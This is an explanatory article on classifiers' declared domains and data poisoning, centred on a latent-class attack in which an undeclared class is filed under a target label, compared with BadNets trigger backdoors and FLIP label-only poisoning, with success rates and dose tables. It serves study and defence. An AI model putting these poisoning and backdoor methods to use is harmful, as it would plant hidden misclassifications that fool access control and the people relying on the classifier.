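# A classifier's declared domain, and the security risk of training data from outside it

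## What a classifier's declared domain is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that read handwritten postcodes off envelopes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines classification as "predicting which of a set of discrete categories an input belongs to". Most classifiers today are machine-learning models. A training program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels that people have attached to a collection of examples.

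A classifier's declared domain is the set of classes its makers say it handles, together with the inputs that belong to those classes. For a postcode reader, that means handwritten digits, but if it is given a drawing of a snowman, it will still return a digit. This gap between the declared domain and what the classifier accepts becomes a security problem when the training data contains inputs from outside the domain, each labelled as one of the declared classes. These inputs may be there by accident, or an attacker may have added them. A model trained on such data can learn to accept them as members of the declared class, and the usual accuracy test will not detect this.

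### A function with no way to decline

A classifier is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{1, \dots, K\}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs and $K$ is the number of labels. If the inputs are 32-by-32 colour images, the size used in the research dataset CIFAR-10, each one consists of 3,072 integers from 0 to 255, so $\mathcal{X}$ contains roughly $10^{7398}$ images. Almost all of them look like television static, but the function still assigns each one a label.

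For images the classifier is usually a neural network, which first computes one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The classifier returns the label with the highest probability. Each training sample has a label $y$, and training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. The loss is zero only when the labelled class has a probability of 1, so every sample pushes the network to give its label a higher probability, whether or not the label is right.

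Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so with three classes at least one gets a third or more. They depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 4, 3 and 0 give probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%, and scores of −96, −97 and −100 give exactly the same probabilities. If a network computed a very low score for every class, which might mean "none of these", the softmax probabilities wouldn't show it.

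*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) illustrates the consequence with an imaginary medical insurer. The insurer trains a model to sort applicants into three categories: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. When the model receives the records of a nearsighted patient, it must put the patient in one of these categories because it has only as many outputs as there were classes in training. Papernot counts the result as an error. On his account, better training would not help, because even a model that had recovered the training distribution perfectly would have to pick a category. The insurer's system lacks a check on inputs before they reach the model.

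Whether it is correct to classify a nearsighted patient as "low risk" depends on what the insurer declared the category to mean, and the model contains no record of that. The prediction may well be correct if "low risk" means "neither cancer nor diabetes", but it is wrong if the category means "healthy in every respect".

Rejecting any input for which the top probability is low is a partial fix. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) describes the hope that, although a deep network always has a most likely class, all the probabilities might be small for an unknown object. According to *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024), classifiers do tend to produce lower softmax probabilities for unknown classes, but networks also confidently place unknown classes among the known ones. The paper concludes that methods based on softmax still suffer from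 the way the networks were trained. Papernot adds that an attacker can adapt to whatever threshold the defender picks, with some extra effort.

Another repair is to add a class called "other". This works for the kinds of things its makers thought to collect, but *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* points out that nobody can collect examples of every unknown object. The extra class changes $K$ to $K+1$, and the function must still assign every input to one of its classes. Engineers can also put an out-of-distribution detector, a separate program that flags unfamiliar inputs, in front of the classifier, but the detector is part of the surrounding system and doesn't change $f$.

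### Three ways to state the domain

The phrase "declared classification domain" has no settled meaning. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) uses it for the list of $K$ known classes, and uses "declared task" and "declared label space" for much the same thing. Other researchers define the domain by the inputs or by a written statement of purpose, and these definitions do not always agree.

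The simplest way to declare a classifier's domain is to list its classes. An input is inside the domain if its true class is on the list. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) are sceptical about most attempts to define what lies outside a model's domain, but they find this boundary comparatively clear. Their example is a frog shown to a classifier for cats and dogs, which cannot classify it correctly. The list is harder to apply when the true class is itself in doubt. They show a picture of a dog, brightened so heavily that it has lost most of its detail, and ask whether it is still a dog.

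One can also describe a domain by the inputs themselves, as a region of the input space. Duin and Pekalska (2005), in *Domain based classification*, define a domain as a bounded set, meaning that any two members lie closer together than some fixed distance $r$. Each class $i$ has its own region and an indicator function $G_i(x)$, which equals 1 if the region accepts $x$ and 0 otherwise. Every $G_i(x)$ can be 0 at once, so "none of these" is a possible result. They assign such an input to the class with the nearest boundary only if the application requires a single decision. They preferred regions to probability distributions because the builder of a face detector, for instance, cannot estimate the distribution of non-faces without knowing where people will use the detector.

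A common version of this approach ties the region to the training data. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the usual definition in open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that meet classes not on their list when in use. The closed space is a set of balls that encloses the entire training set, and everything else is open space. In out-of-distribution detection, an input is inside the domain if it comes from the same distribution as the training data.

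The boundary of the training distribution is hard to find. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images step by step, and their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These results don't show at which point the images left the distribution. The researchers conclude that, strictly, only the training samples themselves are certainly inside it. NIST's glossary counts as out-of-distribution any data from a different time, and possibly from different conditions, than the training data. Taken literally, that includes nearly everything a classifier receives once it is in use.

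A boundary computed from the training data cannot show that some of that data came from outside the domain. If pictures of cats have slipped into the training set of a classifier that has no "cat" class, balls that enclose the whole training set also enclose the cats, and a distribution estimated from the data includes them. Detecting the cats as out of domain requires a statement of the domain made independently of the data, and the list of classes is the most basic such statement.

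A written purpose can also declare a classifier's domain. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, adopt the word "contract" for an explicit statement of how a predictor should behave, concrete enough that a test could prove it false. The "intended purpose" of a system in European Union law is a related idea. A written purpose can specify things that a list of classes leaves out, such as the type of camera, the time of day, or who will rely on the answer.

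An invented example shows how far these statements can disagree. A classifier sorts pictures from a stable-yard camera into dog, horse and sheep. It was trained only on colour photographs taken by day. One night somebody replaces the camera with an infrared one, which produces a glowing grey image of a horse.

This picture is inside the domain if the class list defines it, since "horse" is on the list. It is outside if the distribution of inputs defines the domain. Guérin and colleagues call such a case covariate shift, meaning that the conditions have changed but a valid answer still exists. If the written purpose defines the domain, the result depends on the wording. "Identifies animals in the yard" includes the picture, while "identifies animals in daytime colour photographs" excludes it.

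If a cat crosses the same yard at noon, the class list excludes it, but a region drawn loosely around the training pictures may well include it, because the straw, light and camera are the same. The purpose "identifies animals in the yard" doesn't exclude the cat either, since a cat is an animal in the yard.

A workable definition of a classifier's declared domain is its list of classes plus any stated conditions of use. An out-of-domain sample is an input that belongs to none of those classes or falls outside those conditions. If no conditions are stated, an infrared image of a horse is in-domain for a classifier with a horse class.

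The declared domain also differs from what Guérin and colleagues call the model's scope, which is the set of inputs the classifier gets right. A daytime horse that the classifier mistakes for a sheep is in the domain but out of scope. The infrared horse is in scope if the classifier gets it right, even when the declared domain covers only daytime images. The cat is never in scope, because no correct output exists for it.

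### Which out-of-domain cases need protection

Most inputs outside a classifier's domain do not matter. For example, nobody gains anything when a postcode reader labels a picture of a snowman as a 7. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for language models, which are programs that generate text. It starts from a target domain, such as answers to health questions, and divides everything else into content that needs "active protection measures" and content that can be left alone.

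Two questions can help separate out-of-domain text that poses a security risk from out-of-domain text that doesn't. The first is whether an adversary would have a motive to obtain the text. The second is whether the text could harm users, the deployer or anyone else. If a health chatbot repeats "The sky is blue", it has left its domain, but the answer to both questions is no. With instructions for tax fraud, both answers are yes. A love poem is less clear. It doesn't harm the reader, but users might ask for poems often enough to raise the deployer's costs, so the deployer may decide to guard against poems too.

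Emde and colleagues use this division to define the guarantee they want, which is that, for any prompt, the probability of any particular response in the protected-against set stays below some small number $\varepsilon$. For a system that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one such response a year, they put $\varepsilon$ at about $10^{-9}$. Nobody can list the whole set, so they check the bound on a finite sample. This kind of guarantee is only as good as the choice of sample, and the same difficulty arises with classifiers.

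Their distinction concerns a language model's outputs. They did not apply it to a classifier's inputs, but the same two questions can be asked there. Suppose a hatch in the stable yard opens whenever the classifier returns "dog". Static that occasionally opens the hatch is a nuisance, whereas a cat that can open it every time has reliable access. Yang and colleagues mention more serious possible uses of their attack, such as defeating an access-control system or making a classifier label a "foe" as a "friend". Their experiments used small research image sets.

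### Poisoning, backdoors and two kinds of wrong label

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change what a model learns. In NIST's taxonomy, the attacker controls part of the training data and either inserts new samples or modifies existing ones. The attacker may aim only to make the model perform worse, or may aim to make it give a particular wrong response.

A backdoor is a hidden wrong response that a classifier learns in training, and a trigger is the pattern that sets it off. Someone attacking the stable-yard classifier might paste a small white square into the corner of some horse pictures in the training data and label them "dog". If the attack works, the trained classifier still recognizes ordinary horses but labels a horse "dog" when the picture has a white square in the corner. The attacker has to alter both the training data and, later, the picture that the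 camera delivers. According to NIST, no other attacks in the literature require both. The trigger also has to be rare in normal operation, or the wrong answers would arouse suspicion.

A wrong label can do its work without any pattern in the picture. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, separated two cases that earlier work had run together. In closed-set mislabelling the true class of the sample is on the list, and the label names a different class from the list. In open-set mislabelling the true class is not on the list at all. They set out the possibilities for a small dataset of jasmine flowers and cats. For the stable-yard classifier, which has no "cat" class, the same scheme looks like this:

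| What the picture shows | Label "dog" | Label "horse" | Label "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | correct | closed-set | closed-set |
| Horse | closed-set | correct | closed-set |
| Sheep | closed-set | closed-set | correct |
| Cat | open-set | open-set | open-set |

The bottom row has no correct cell, which limits how its labels can be repaired. A horse labelled "dog" has a correct label in the dataset, and many repair methods before 2018 estimated that label or adjusted the loss as if it were known. Wang and colleagues point out that this does not work for a sample whose true class is not in the dataset. Someone has to remove the cat, reduce its weight in training, or add a class for it. Wang and colleagues expected open-set mislabelling wherever people gather data fast, for example by running a search query and labelling every image it returns with the query word. Their illustration includes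 a zoo map and a cartoon character among the images labelled "jasmine" or "cat".

The boundary between the two cases is sometimes unclear. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues also counted ruined CIFAR-10 images as open-set samples. These images were covered in random noise, had three quarters of their area blacked or whited out, or were shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels and enlarged again. The true class of an aeroplane picture ruined in this way could still be "aeroplane", or it could have no true class. Guérin and colleagues raised the same question about their over-bright picture of a dog.

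More recent work keeps the distinction and sometimes adds to it. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) defines both kinds of noise by whether the true label falls within the "known label space", and then equates closed-set noise with in-distribution data and open-set noise with out-of-distribution data. The infrared horse is a counterexample, because labelling it "dog" is closed-set noise, yet the image is out-of-distribution by any ordinary standard.

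The term "open-set" is used for two different problems. Open-set recognition deals with inputs from undeclared classes that arrive when the classifier is in use, while open-set mislabelling deals with such inputs already in the training data. A cat in the "dog" folder looks the same whether a hurried annotator or an attacker put it there, but only the attacker's case is called "poisoning". Either way, an undeclared class that appears in the training data under a declared label is a latent class, and the declared class it is labelled as is the target class. An attacker can exploit a latent class without a trigger, for example by showing the stable-yard classifier a cat.

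### What a test from inside the domain cannot measure

Engineers normally judge a classifier by running it on samples kept out of training and measuring the share it labels correctly. If all the samples come from the declared classes, that share is the clean accuracy.

Let $D$ be the declared domain, and let $f$ and $g$ be two classifiers that return the same label for every input in $D$. Outside $D$ they may differ as much as one likes. Take any test set of $n$ samples $(x_i, y_i)$ with every $x_i$ in $D$. The accuracy of $f$ is

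$$\mathrm{acc}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Since every $x_i$ lies in $D$, $f(x_i) = g(x_i)$, so each term of the sum is the same for $g$ as for $f$. Hence $\mathrm{acc}(f) = \mathrm{acc}(g)$.

The argument does not depend on $n$ or on how the tester picked the samples, so a million test images separate the two classifiers no better than a hundred. It also applies to any other score that uses only the returned labels on those samples, such as the error rate for each class. If only ten inputs lay outside $D$ and there were three labels, $3^{10}$ = 59,049 different classifiers would agree on all of $D$ and get the same score. For real images, almost all of $\mathcal{X}$ lies outside $D$, so the number is far larger.

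In the stable yard, $f$ might be a classifier trained on clean data, which labels each cat "dog", "horse" or "sheep" depending on which it resembles. Then $g$ treats dogs, horses and sheep exactly as $f$ does but labels every cat "dog". Testing on dogs, horses and sheep therefore can't reveal which of the two classifiers is connected to the hatch.

The tester first has to think of adding cats to the test set. Even then, $f$ and $g$ will have equal accuracy, because no label on the list is correct for a cat and both score zero on the cats. To find a difference, the tester has to record which labels the cats receive and compare them with a clean classifier's labels. The comparison is necessary because a clean classifier must also give each cat a label from the list, and it will label many of them "dog".

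A contaminated model will differ a little from a clean one even inside its domain $D$, because training on extra cats changes parameters that the network also uses for dogs. The poisoned classifiers of Yang and colleagues did lose a little clean accuracy on average. But a small loss is informative only to someone who knows what the clean model would have scored, and only if the loss is larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

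Models with equal scores can also behave differently when no attacker is involved. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same score on held-out data. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values, and then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on specially designed inputs. They used production-grade training procedures for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In every application, they found models that had equivalent held-out scores but performed differently on the stress tests.

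These findings support the argument from a slightly different angle. The stress tests look at subgroups of a test set, inputs under changed conditions, and altered copies of the same input. In most of these tests a right answer still exists, so the findings apply more directly to the infrared horse than to the cat. The models tested also differed by chance, whereas a poisoner chooses the inputs on which a model will behave differently.

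The test data may not be clean either. Engineers often make a test set by setting aside a random part of the collection they train on. If cats got into the "dog" folder before the split, some of them end up in the test set labeled "dog". Suppose a test set of 1,000 pictures contains 50 such cats, and both classifiers are right on 900 of the other 950. The contaminated classifier returns "dog" for 48 of the cats and the clean one for 20, so the contaminated classifier scores 94.8% and the clean one 92.0%. An engineer who chooses by score will install the contaminated one.

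## An undeclared class trained into a known one

The stable-yard classifier that labels every cat "dog" is an invented example, but Yang, Miller and Kesidis trained 180 classifiers to have this kind of fault for a paper published in June 2026. They named the method a latent-class attack. The attacker puts a latent class into the training data and later gives the model new samples of it. If the attack works, the model labels those samples as the target class.

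### The poisoned training set

Let the declared classes be $1, \dots, K$. The attacker picks a latent class $\ell$ and a target class $t$. The training set then has a clean part $S$ and a poisoned part $P$:

$$S = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\}, \qquad P = \{(u_1, t), \dots, (u_m, t)\}$$

Each $x_i$ belongs to the declared class $y_i$, and each $u_j$ belongs to $\ell$. The poisoning rate is $m/n$. In the stable yard, $K$ is 3, $\ell$ is "cat" and $t$ is "dog".

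The training program lowers the cross-entropy loss over both parts together:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \; - \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_t(u_j)$$

The two sums have the same form, so a cat labelled "dog" affects training in the same way as a dog does. The slope of a sample's loss with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the labelled class and $p_k$ otherwise. Suppose that at some point in training, a cat picture labelled "dog" gets probabilities of 20% for "dog", 50% for "horse" and 30% for "sheep". The slopes are then −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its slope, so it raises the score for "dog" and lowers the other two until the probability of "dog" is close to 1.

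If the mislabelled samples came from a declared class, correctly labelled samples of the same class would counteract the wrong labels. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) reports an experiment that gave one CIFAR-10 class the label of another with probability $p$ and trained a network until it made no errors on the training set. On new images from that class, the network gave the wrong label at close to the same rate, so at $p = 0.4$ it mislabels roughly 40% of them. The class makes up a tenth of the test set, so clean accuracy drops by about four percentage points, which an ordinary test can detect.

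All training images of a latent class are mislabelled as $t$, however many there are. A test set drawn from the declared classes contains no images of the latent class.

Training data from declared classes that look similar to the undeclared one can still partly counteract the attack. If the attacker labels the cats "sheep", the dog pictures in the training set push the network towards classifying cat-like images as "dog". To fit both groups, the network needs features that separate cats from dogs, as it would if "cat" were a declared class. It doesn't need those features if the attacker labels the cats "dog".

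### Two kinds of animal under one label

Yang, Miller and Kesidis say the latent class becomes a sub-class of the target class. An experiment by a different Yang suggests that the two classes, such as cats and dogs, stay distinct inside the model rather than blending into a single vague category.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on the five merged labels. They then examined its last-layer representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each image just before the class scores. By the end of training, all images with the same label had nearly the same representation. But each of the five groups still contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes, and these remained after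 1,000 passes through the training data.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also measured how much of the original labelling survived. They used a clustering program to split each group in two without access to the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the result. This classifier identified the ten original classes in new images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

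Each merged class in this experiment resembles a poisoned target class, though the researchers were not studying attacks and merged every class rather than just two. The result makes it likely that a network trained on a "dog" class poisoned with cats keeps the cats in a separate cluster. It labels both clusters "dog" because both were labeled that way in the training data. Yang, Miller and Kesidis built a detector that looks for traces of such a cluster in a trained model.

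The separate cluster also explains why the attacker needs no trigger. A trigger backdoor has to split one declared class in two, and the trigger is what distinguishes the two parts. Cats already differ from dogs, horses and sheep in ways that a network can learn, so the attacker can use an unaltered picture of a cat.

### Ninety pairs on two datasets

Yang, Miller and Kesidis ran the attack on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet, another research collection of small photographs. In each dataset, they used each of the ten classes in turn as the latent class and declared the other nine. For each latent class, they tried each of the nine declared classes as the target, which gave 90 attacked models per dataset. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34, a deeper network of the same type, for Tiny-ImageNet.

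They also trained ten clean models per dataset. Each of these leaves out one class entirely, from both training and testing, and learns the other nine with correct labels. The averages over all the models were:

| | CIFAR-10 | Ten Tiny-ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 93.4% | 77.2% |
| Clean accuracy, attacked models | 93.0% | 72.6% |
| Clean accuracy, clean models | 93.5% | 74.0% |

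The attack success rate and clean accuracy were both much lower on Tiny-ImageNet. On both datasets, the attacked models recognized the latent class about as reliably as the declared classes, as one would expect if training treats the latent class like any other part of the data. The attack success rate was even slightly higher than clean accuracy, possibly because the attack still succeeds when a model cannot tell the latent class from the target class.

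The attack lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by half a percentage point. *Quantitative Analysis of Image Classification Techniques for Memory-Constrained Devices* (2020) reports that CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. The nine declared classes therefore have 9,000 test images, so half a percentage point is 45 images.

Even without an attack, accuracy varies from one nine-class task to another. *Deep Unlearning* (2023) reports a mean accuracy of 94.81% for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points across the ten choices of class. The attack lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about as much as this normal variation. The loss on Tiny-ImageNet is larger, at 1.4 points.

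### What an unpoisoned model does with the same images

The attack success rate of 93.4% is the share of latent-class images that received the target label. Some of them would have received it without the poison, since a clean nine-class model must also give each of them one of its nine labels.

The average size of this effect follows from arithmetic alone. Let $b(\ell, t)$ be the share of test images from class $\ell$ that a clean model, trained without $\ell$, labels $t$. Every image gets exactly one label, so for each latent class the nine shares add up to 1:

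$$\sum_{t \neq \ell} b(\ell, t) = 1$$

Their average is therefore exactly 1/9, however the model distributes the images. The average over all 90 pairs is the same:

$$\frac{1}{90} \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t \neq \ell} b(\ell, t) = \frac{10}{90} = \frac{1}{9} \approx 11.1\%$$

The poison raised the average share from 11.1% to 93.4% on CIFAR-10, an increase of 82.3 percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet the increase was 66.1 points. Using a different clean model could not change these increases by much, because the baseline average is fixed.

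The baseline for a single pair can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the paper doesn't report it. Research on class unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget one class, gives some idea of the range. Researchers compare their results with a model retrained without the class, which is the same as a clean nine-class model.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, found that a ResNet-18 trained without CIFAR-10's automobiles tended to classify them as trucks. They also trained a small classifier to tell trucks from the other declared classes by the network's truck score alone. It classified 90.1% of the automobiles as trucks, averaged over three networks. Most automobiles therefore get truck scores typical of real trucks, although the share that the networks themselves would label "truck" may differ, since another class could score even higher.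 The same test classified 74.6% of handwritten 8s as 3s when the network was trained without 8s.

Images from other excluded classes receive a wider range of labels. According to *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (2024), a CIFAR-10 network retrained without dogs labels many dog images "cat", "horse" or "deer".

Suppose a clean model labels 80% of automobiles "truck". Poisoning can then raise that rate by at most 20 percentage points, and an attacker who wants a car classified as "truck" has little need to poison the training data. The other eight target classes share the remaining 20%, an average of 2.5% each, so nearly all of any attack success on them is due to the poison.

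Similar-looking pairs cannot explain the high averages, though. For each latent class, at most one target can have a baseline above 50%, because two would add up to more than 100%. So at most ten of the 90 pairs start above 50%. Even if the attack succeeded perfectly on those ten, the other 80 would still have to average about 92.6% on CIFAR-10 and about 74% on Tiny-ImageNet.

The baseline matters more when somebody wants to judge a particular model. If a tester finds that a classifier labels 85% of automobiles "truck", an attacker may have caused this, or the classifier may do it simply because it has no automobile class. If it labels 85% of them "frog", poisoning is a much better explanation. Yang, Miller and Kesidis already had the clean models needed for a full table of baselines, and would only have had to run each left-out class through the model trained without it.

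Baselines matter in trigger attacks too, but they are usually much smaller there. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured what they call the clean-label floor, the share of triggered images that a network trained on correct labels assigns to the attacker's class by ordinary error. It was 6.1% for dogs labelled "cat" and 0.1% for trucks labelled "deer". They conclude that success rates for different pairs cannot be compared without this floor.

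Their networks had learned all ten classes, so dog images had a correct label. Their clean network classified 92.57% of test images correctly. The remaining 7.43% is spread over nine wrong labels, so the average floor for images without a trigger is about 0.8%. For a latent class, no label is correct, so the average floor is 11.1%, more than thirteen times as high.

### How trigger backdoors differ

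The standard example of a trigger backdoor comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. In one experiment, they added a single bright pixel to the bottom right corner of some images of handwritten digits and changed those images' labels. They, too, tried all 90 ordered pairs of digits, such as training a network to label a 1 with the pixel as a 5. The trained networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the images with the pixel. Their error rate on normal images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's.

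That is a higher success rate than the latent-class attack achieved on CIFAR-10, but the task was also easier. The corner was dark in every normal image, so a network could recognize the trigger by checking one spot. To recognize a latent class, it has to learn what cats look like in different poses and against different backgrounds.

Gu and colleagues also tested their attack on a physical object. They trained a detector for American traffic signs on poisoned images, using stickers the size of a Post-it note as triggers. With each of three stickers, the detector labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence, but no one has published a physical test of the latent-class attack,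 which its inventors tested only on images from the two datasets.

Gu and colleagues formally define a backdoor as successful only if the poisoned model and an honestly trained model return different labels on every input that has the attacker's chosen property. The property could be "contains a bright pixel" or, in principle, "is an automobile". But if an honest nine-class model labels an automobile "truck", a poisoned model that does the same does not meet the definition for that image. The latent-class attack better fits the broader idea of a semantic backdoor, where the trigger is the input's natural content.

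The choice between a trigger and a latent class also affects who can use the backdoor. A trigger is somewhat like a password: only people who know the pattern can use it, and the attacker can pick one that never turns up by chance. By contrast, anybody with a cat can open the stable-yard hatch. If cats cross the yard every day, the hatch will open that often, and the owner will probably investigate. A latent class is therefore most useful to an attacker if it is rare where the classifier operates but easy for the attacker to supply.

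### Attacks that change only labels

As described so far, both kinds of attack add images to the training set. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) asked whether attackers who control only the labels, such as hired annotators, could plant a trigger backdoor. This is difficult because the trigger would never appear in a training image.

Their method, FLIP, first trains "expert" networks on conventionally poisoned data, with triggers in the images, and records how their parameters change. It then searches for labels on the clean images that would make an ordinary network's parameters change in a similar way. Finally, it changes the labels of the images for which the search most strongly favours a wrong label. The attacker supplies only the labels. When the victim trains on them, the network acquires much of the expert's response to the trigger.

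On CIFAR-10, changing 1,000 of the 50,000 labels made a network call 99.4% of trucks "deer" when the images carried a faint wave pattern. Clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 90.68%. The choice of images mattered, since relabelling randomly chosen trucks as "deer" took roughly ten times as many changes to work.

Jha and colleagues contrast their problem with triggerless poisoning, where the attacker wants the model to misclassify unaltered images. They consider triggerless poisoning easy to do with labels alone. A latent-class attack can also be done with labels alone if the images to be labeled already include the undeclared class. An annotator who is supposed to discard everything except dogs, horses and sheep could label the cats "dog", without any search over labels.

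The main differences between the three attacks are as follows:

| | What the attacker changes in training | What the attacker shows the model later | Highest-profile result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, digits | images and labels | a digit with a bright pixel | at least 99.91% success on each of 90 pairs |
| Jha and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | labels only | a truck with a faint wave pattern | 99.4% success |
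| Yang, Miller and Kesidis, CIFAR-10 | a whole class filed under a wrong label | an unaltered image of that class | 93.4% success on average over 90 pairs |

### A single, high poisoning rate

For each attacked CIFAR-10 model, the poison consisted of all 5,000 training images of the latent class. The nine declared classes had 45,000 images between them, so the poisoning rate was

$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{5{,}000}{45{,}000} = \frac{1}{9} \approx 11.1\%$$

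The poisoning rate equals the average baseline of 1/9 because both calculations divide one class among nine. The two numbers are otherwise unrelated, so halving the amount of poison would leave the baseline at 1/9. The poisoning rate is the same for any ten classes of equal size if the attacker uses all of one class.

The 5,000 cat images used as poison made up 10% of the training set but half of the target class, "dog", which was twice as large as every other class. Anyone who counted the images per label or looked at a few dozen pictures would have noticed. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to use far fewer samples, and Yang, Miller and Kesidis did not test any smaller rate.

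Results for trigger backdoors suggest that smaller amounts might work. *CEPA* (2024) states that backdoor attacks with mislabelled samples are highly effective even when the poisoned share of the training set is very low. For FLIP, the relation between dose and effect is known in some detail. Jha and colleagues report these success rates for the wave pattern on CIFAR-10:

| Labels changed | Share of training set | Attack success rate |
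|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% |

A defender can use such a table to estimate how much poison they need to remove. Judging by these figures, cutting 1,500 altered labels to 500 would achieve little, but cutting them to 150 would stop most of the attack. For the latent-class attack, only the two ends of the curve are known. The average is 11.1% with no poison and 93.4% at a poisoning rate of 11.1%.

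The curve may rise early because no correctly labelled cats counteract the mislabelled ones, even when there are only a few. It may rise late because a few dozen cats cover only a small part of the variety of cats, whereas a trigger looks much the same in every image. The shape probably also depends on the pair of classes. Automobiles may need very little poison to be classified as trucks, because a clean model already classifies many of them that way. A narrow latent class may need less than a broad one, and an earlier experiment on face recognition succeeded with only five poisoned samples.

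It also isn't clear whether the share of poisoned samples or their absolute number matters more. *SAGE* (2026) cites earlier research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired internet domains that the dataset still pointed to. That is about a thousandth of the share that Yang, Miller and Kesidis used. But LAION-400M has roughly 400 million images, so 0.01% is about 40,000, eight times the number of poisoned images used to train each CIFAR-10 model. The LAION images come with captions rather than labels from a short list, so the cases aren't directly comparable, but the example shows that a tiny share of a large dataset can contain many examples of one class.

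### From image sets to a gate

Yang, Miller and Kesidis suggest that the attack could be used against access control and against a classifier of friends and foes, but they tested neither use. In their experiments, the latent-class images used to test the model came from the same collection as the poison and matched it in size and style. At a real gate, a particular camera would photograph the intruder in whatever light there was, and the poison might consist of pictures from somewhere else. It is unknown how much the success rate would fall under these conditions. An access-control system may also reject unfamiliar inputs before they reach the classifier.

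Each of the 90 pairs was tried with only one model per dataset. That is enough for a reliable average, but the result for any one pair could partly reflect chance in training.

There seems to have been no independent replication of the attack, or published reply to it, by early October 2026. It would be surprising if the basic effect failed to replicate, since it amounts to a network learning the labels it was given. Details can still change when other people repeat an experiment. Dey and Islam repeated FLIP with 1,500 changed labels and got 99.73% success with the wave pattern, close to the 99.8% that Jha and colleagues had reported. With a small high-contrast patch as the trigger, a single run gave 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original.

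## Out-of-domain samples that enter training data by accident

Cat images can end up in the stable-yard classifier's "dog" folder by accident, and they change the model just as they would if an attacker had put them there. An accident may spread the class over several labels, though, whereas the latent-class attacker puts all of it under one.

Suppose a share $q_k$ of the cats in the training set carries label $k$, and the network cannot yet tell one cat from another. The slope of the loss with respect to score $z_k$, averaged over the cats, is then

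$$p_k - q_k$$

Training moves the network's predicted probabilities for a cat towards the proportions of the labels given to cats in the training data. If all the cats are labelled "dog", the probability of "dog" rises towards 1, whereas if the labels are split evenly among "dog", "horse" and "sheep", the probability of each moves towards a third. A large network can then memorise the label of each training picture, but that gives it no consistent rule for new cats. An accident therefore resembles the attack most closely when the collection process repeatedly gives the same undeclared class the same label.

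### Labels that come from the source

This kind of collection is common because people often label data by its source. Wang and colleagues gathered about 1.2 million pictures with Google's image search and used the search words as labels. Clear queries returned fairly clean results, but the query "jasmine" also returned pictures of the cartoon character mentioned earlier, all of which were labelled "jasmine".

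Nobody knew what share of that collection was mislabelled, or how much of the mislabelling was open-set. The same is true of other web collections that researchers use as tests. *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the noise rate of Food101N, which has more than 310,000 food pictures in 101 categories, as unspecified. For three web collections of aircraft, birds and cars, it reports unreliable labels on over 25% of the training examples. That figure does not separate pictures of the wrong aircraft from pictures of no aircraft. To separate them, someone would have to inspect a sample of the pictures and record, for each wrong label, whether the true class is one of the collection's categories.

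Most experiments avoid the problem by adding a known number of outside images to a clean dataset. Researchers choose the noise rate, usually between 20% and 60%, so it does not show how common such images are in practice.

### Accuracy when outside images replace good ones

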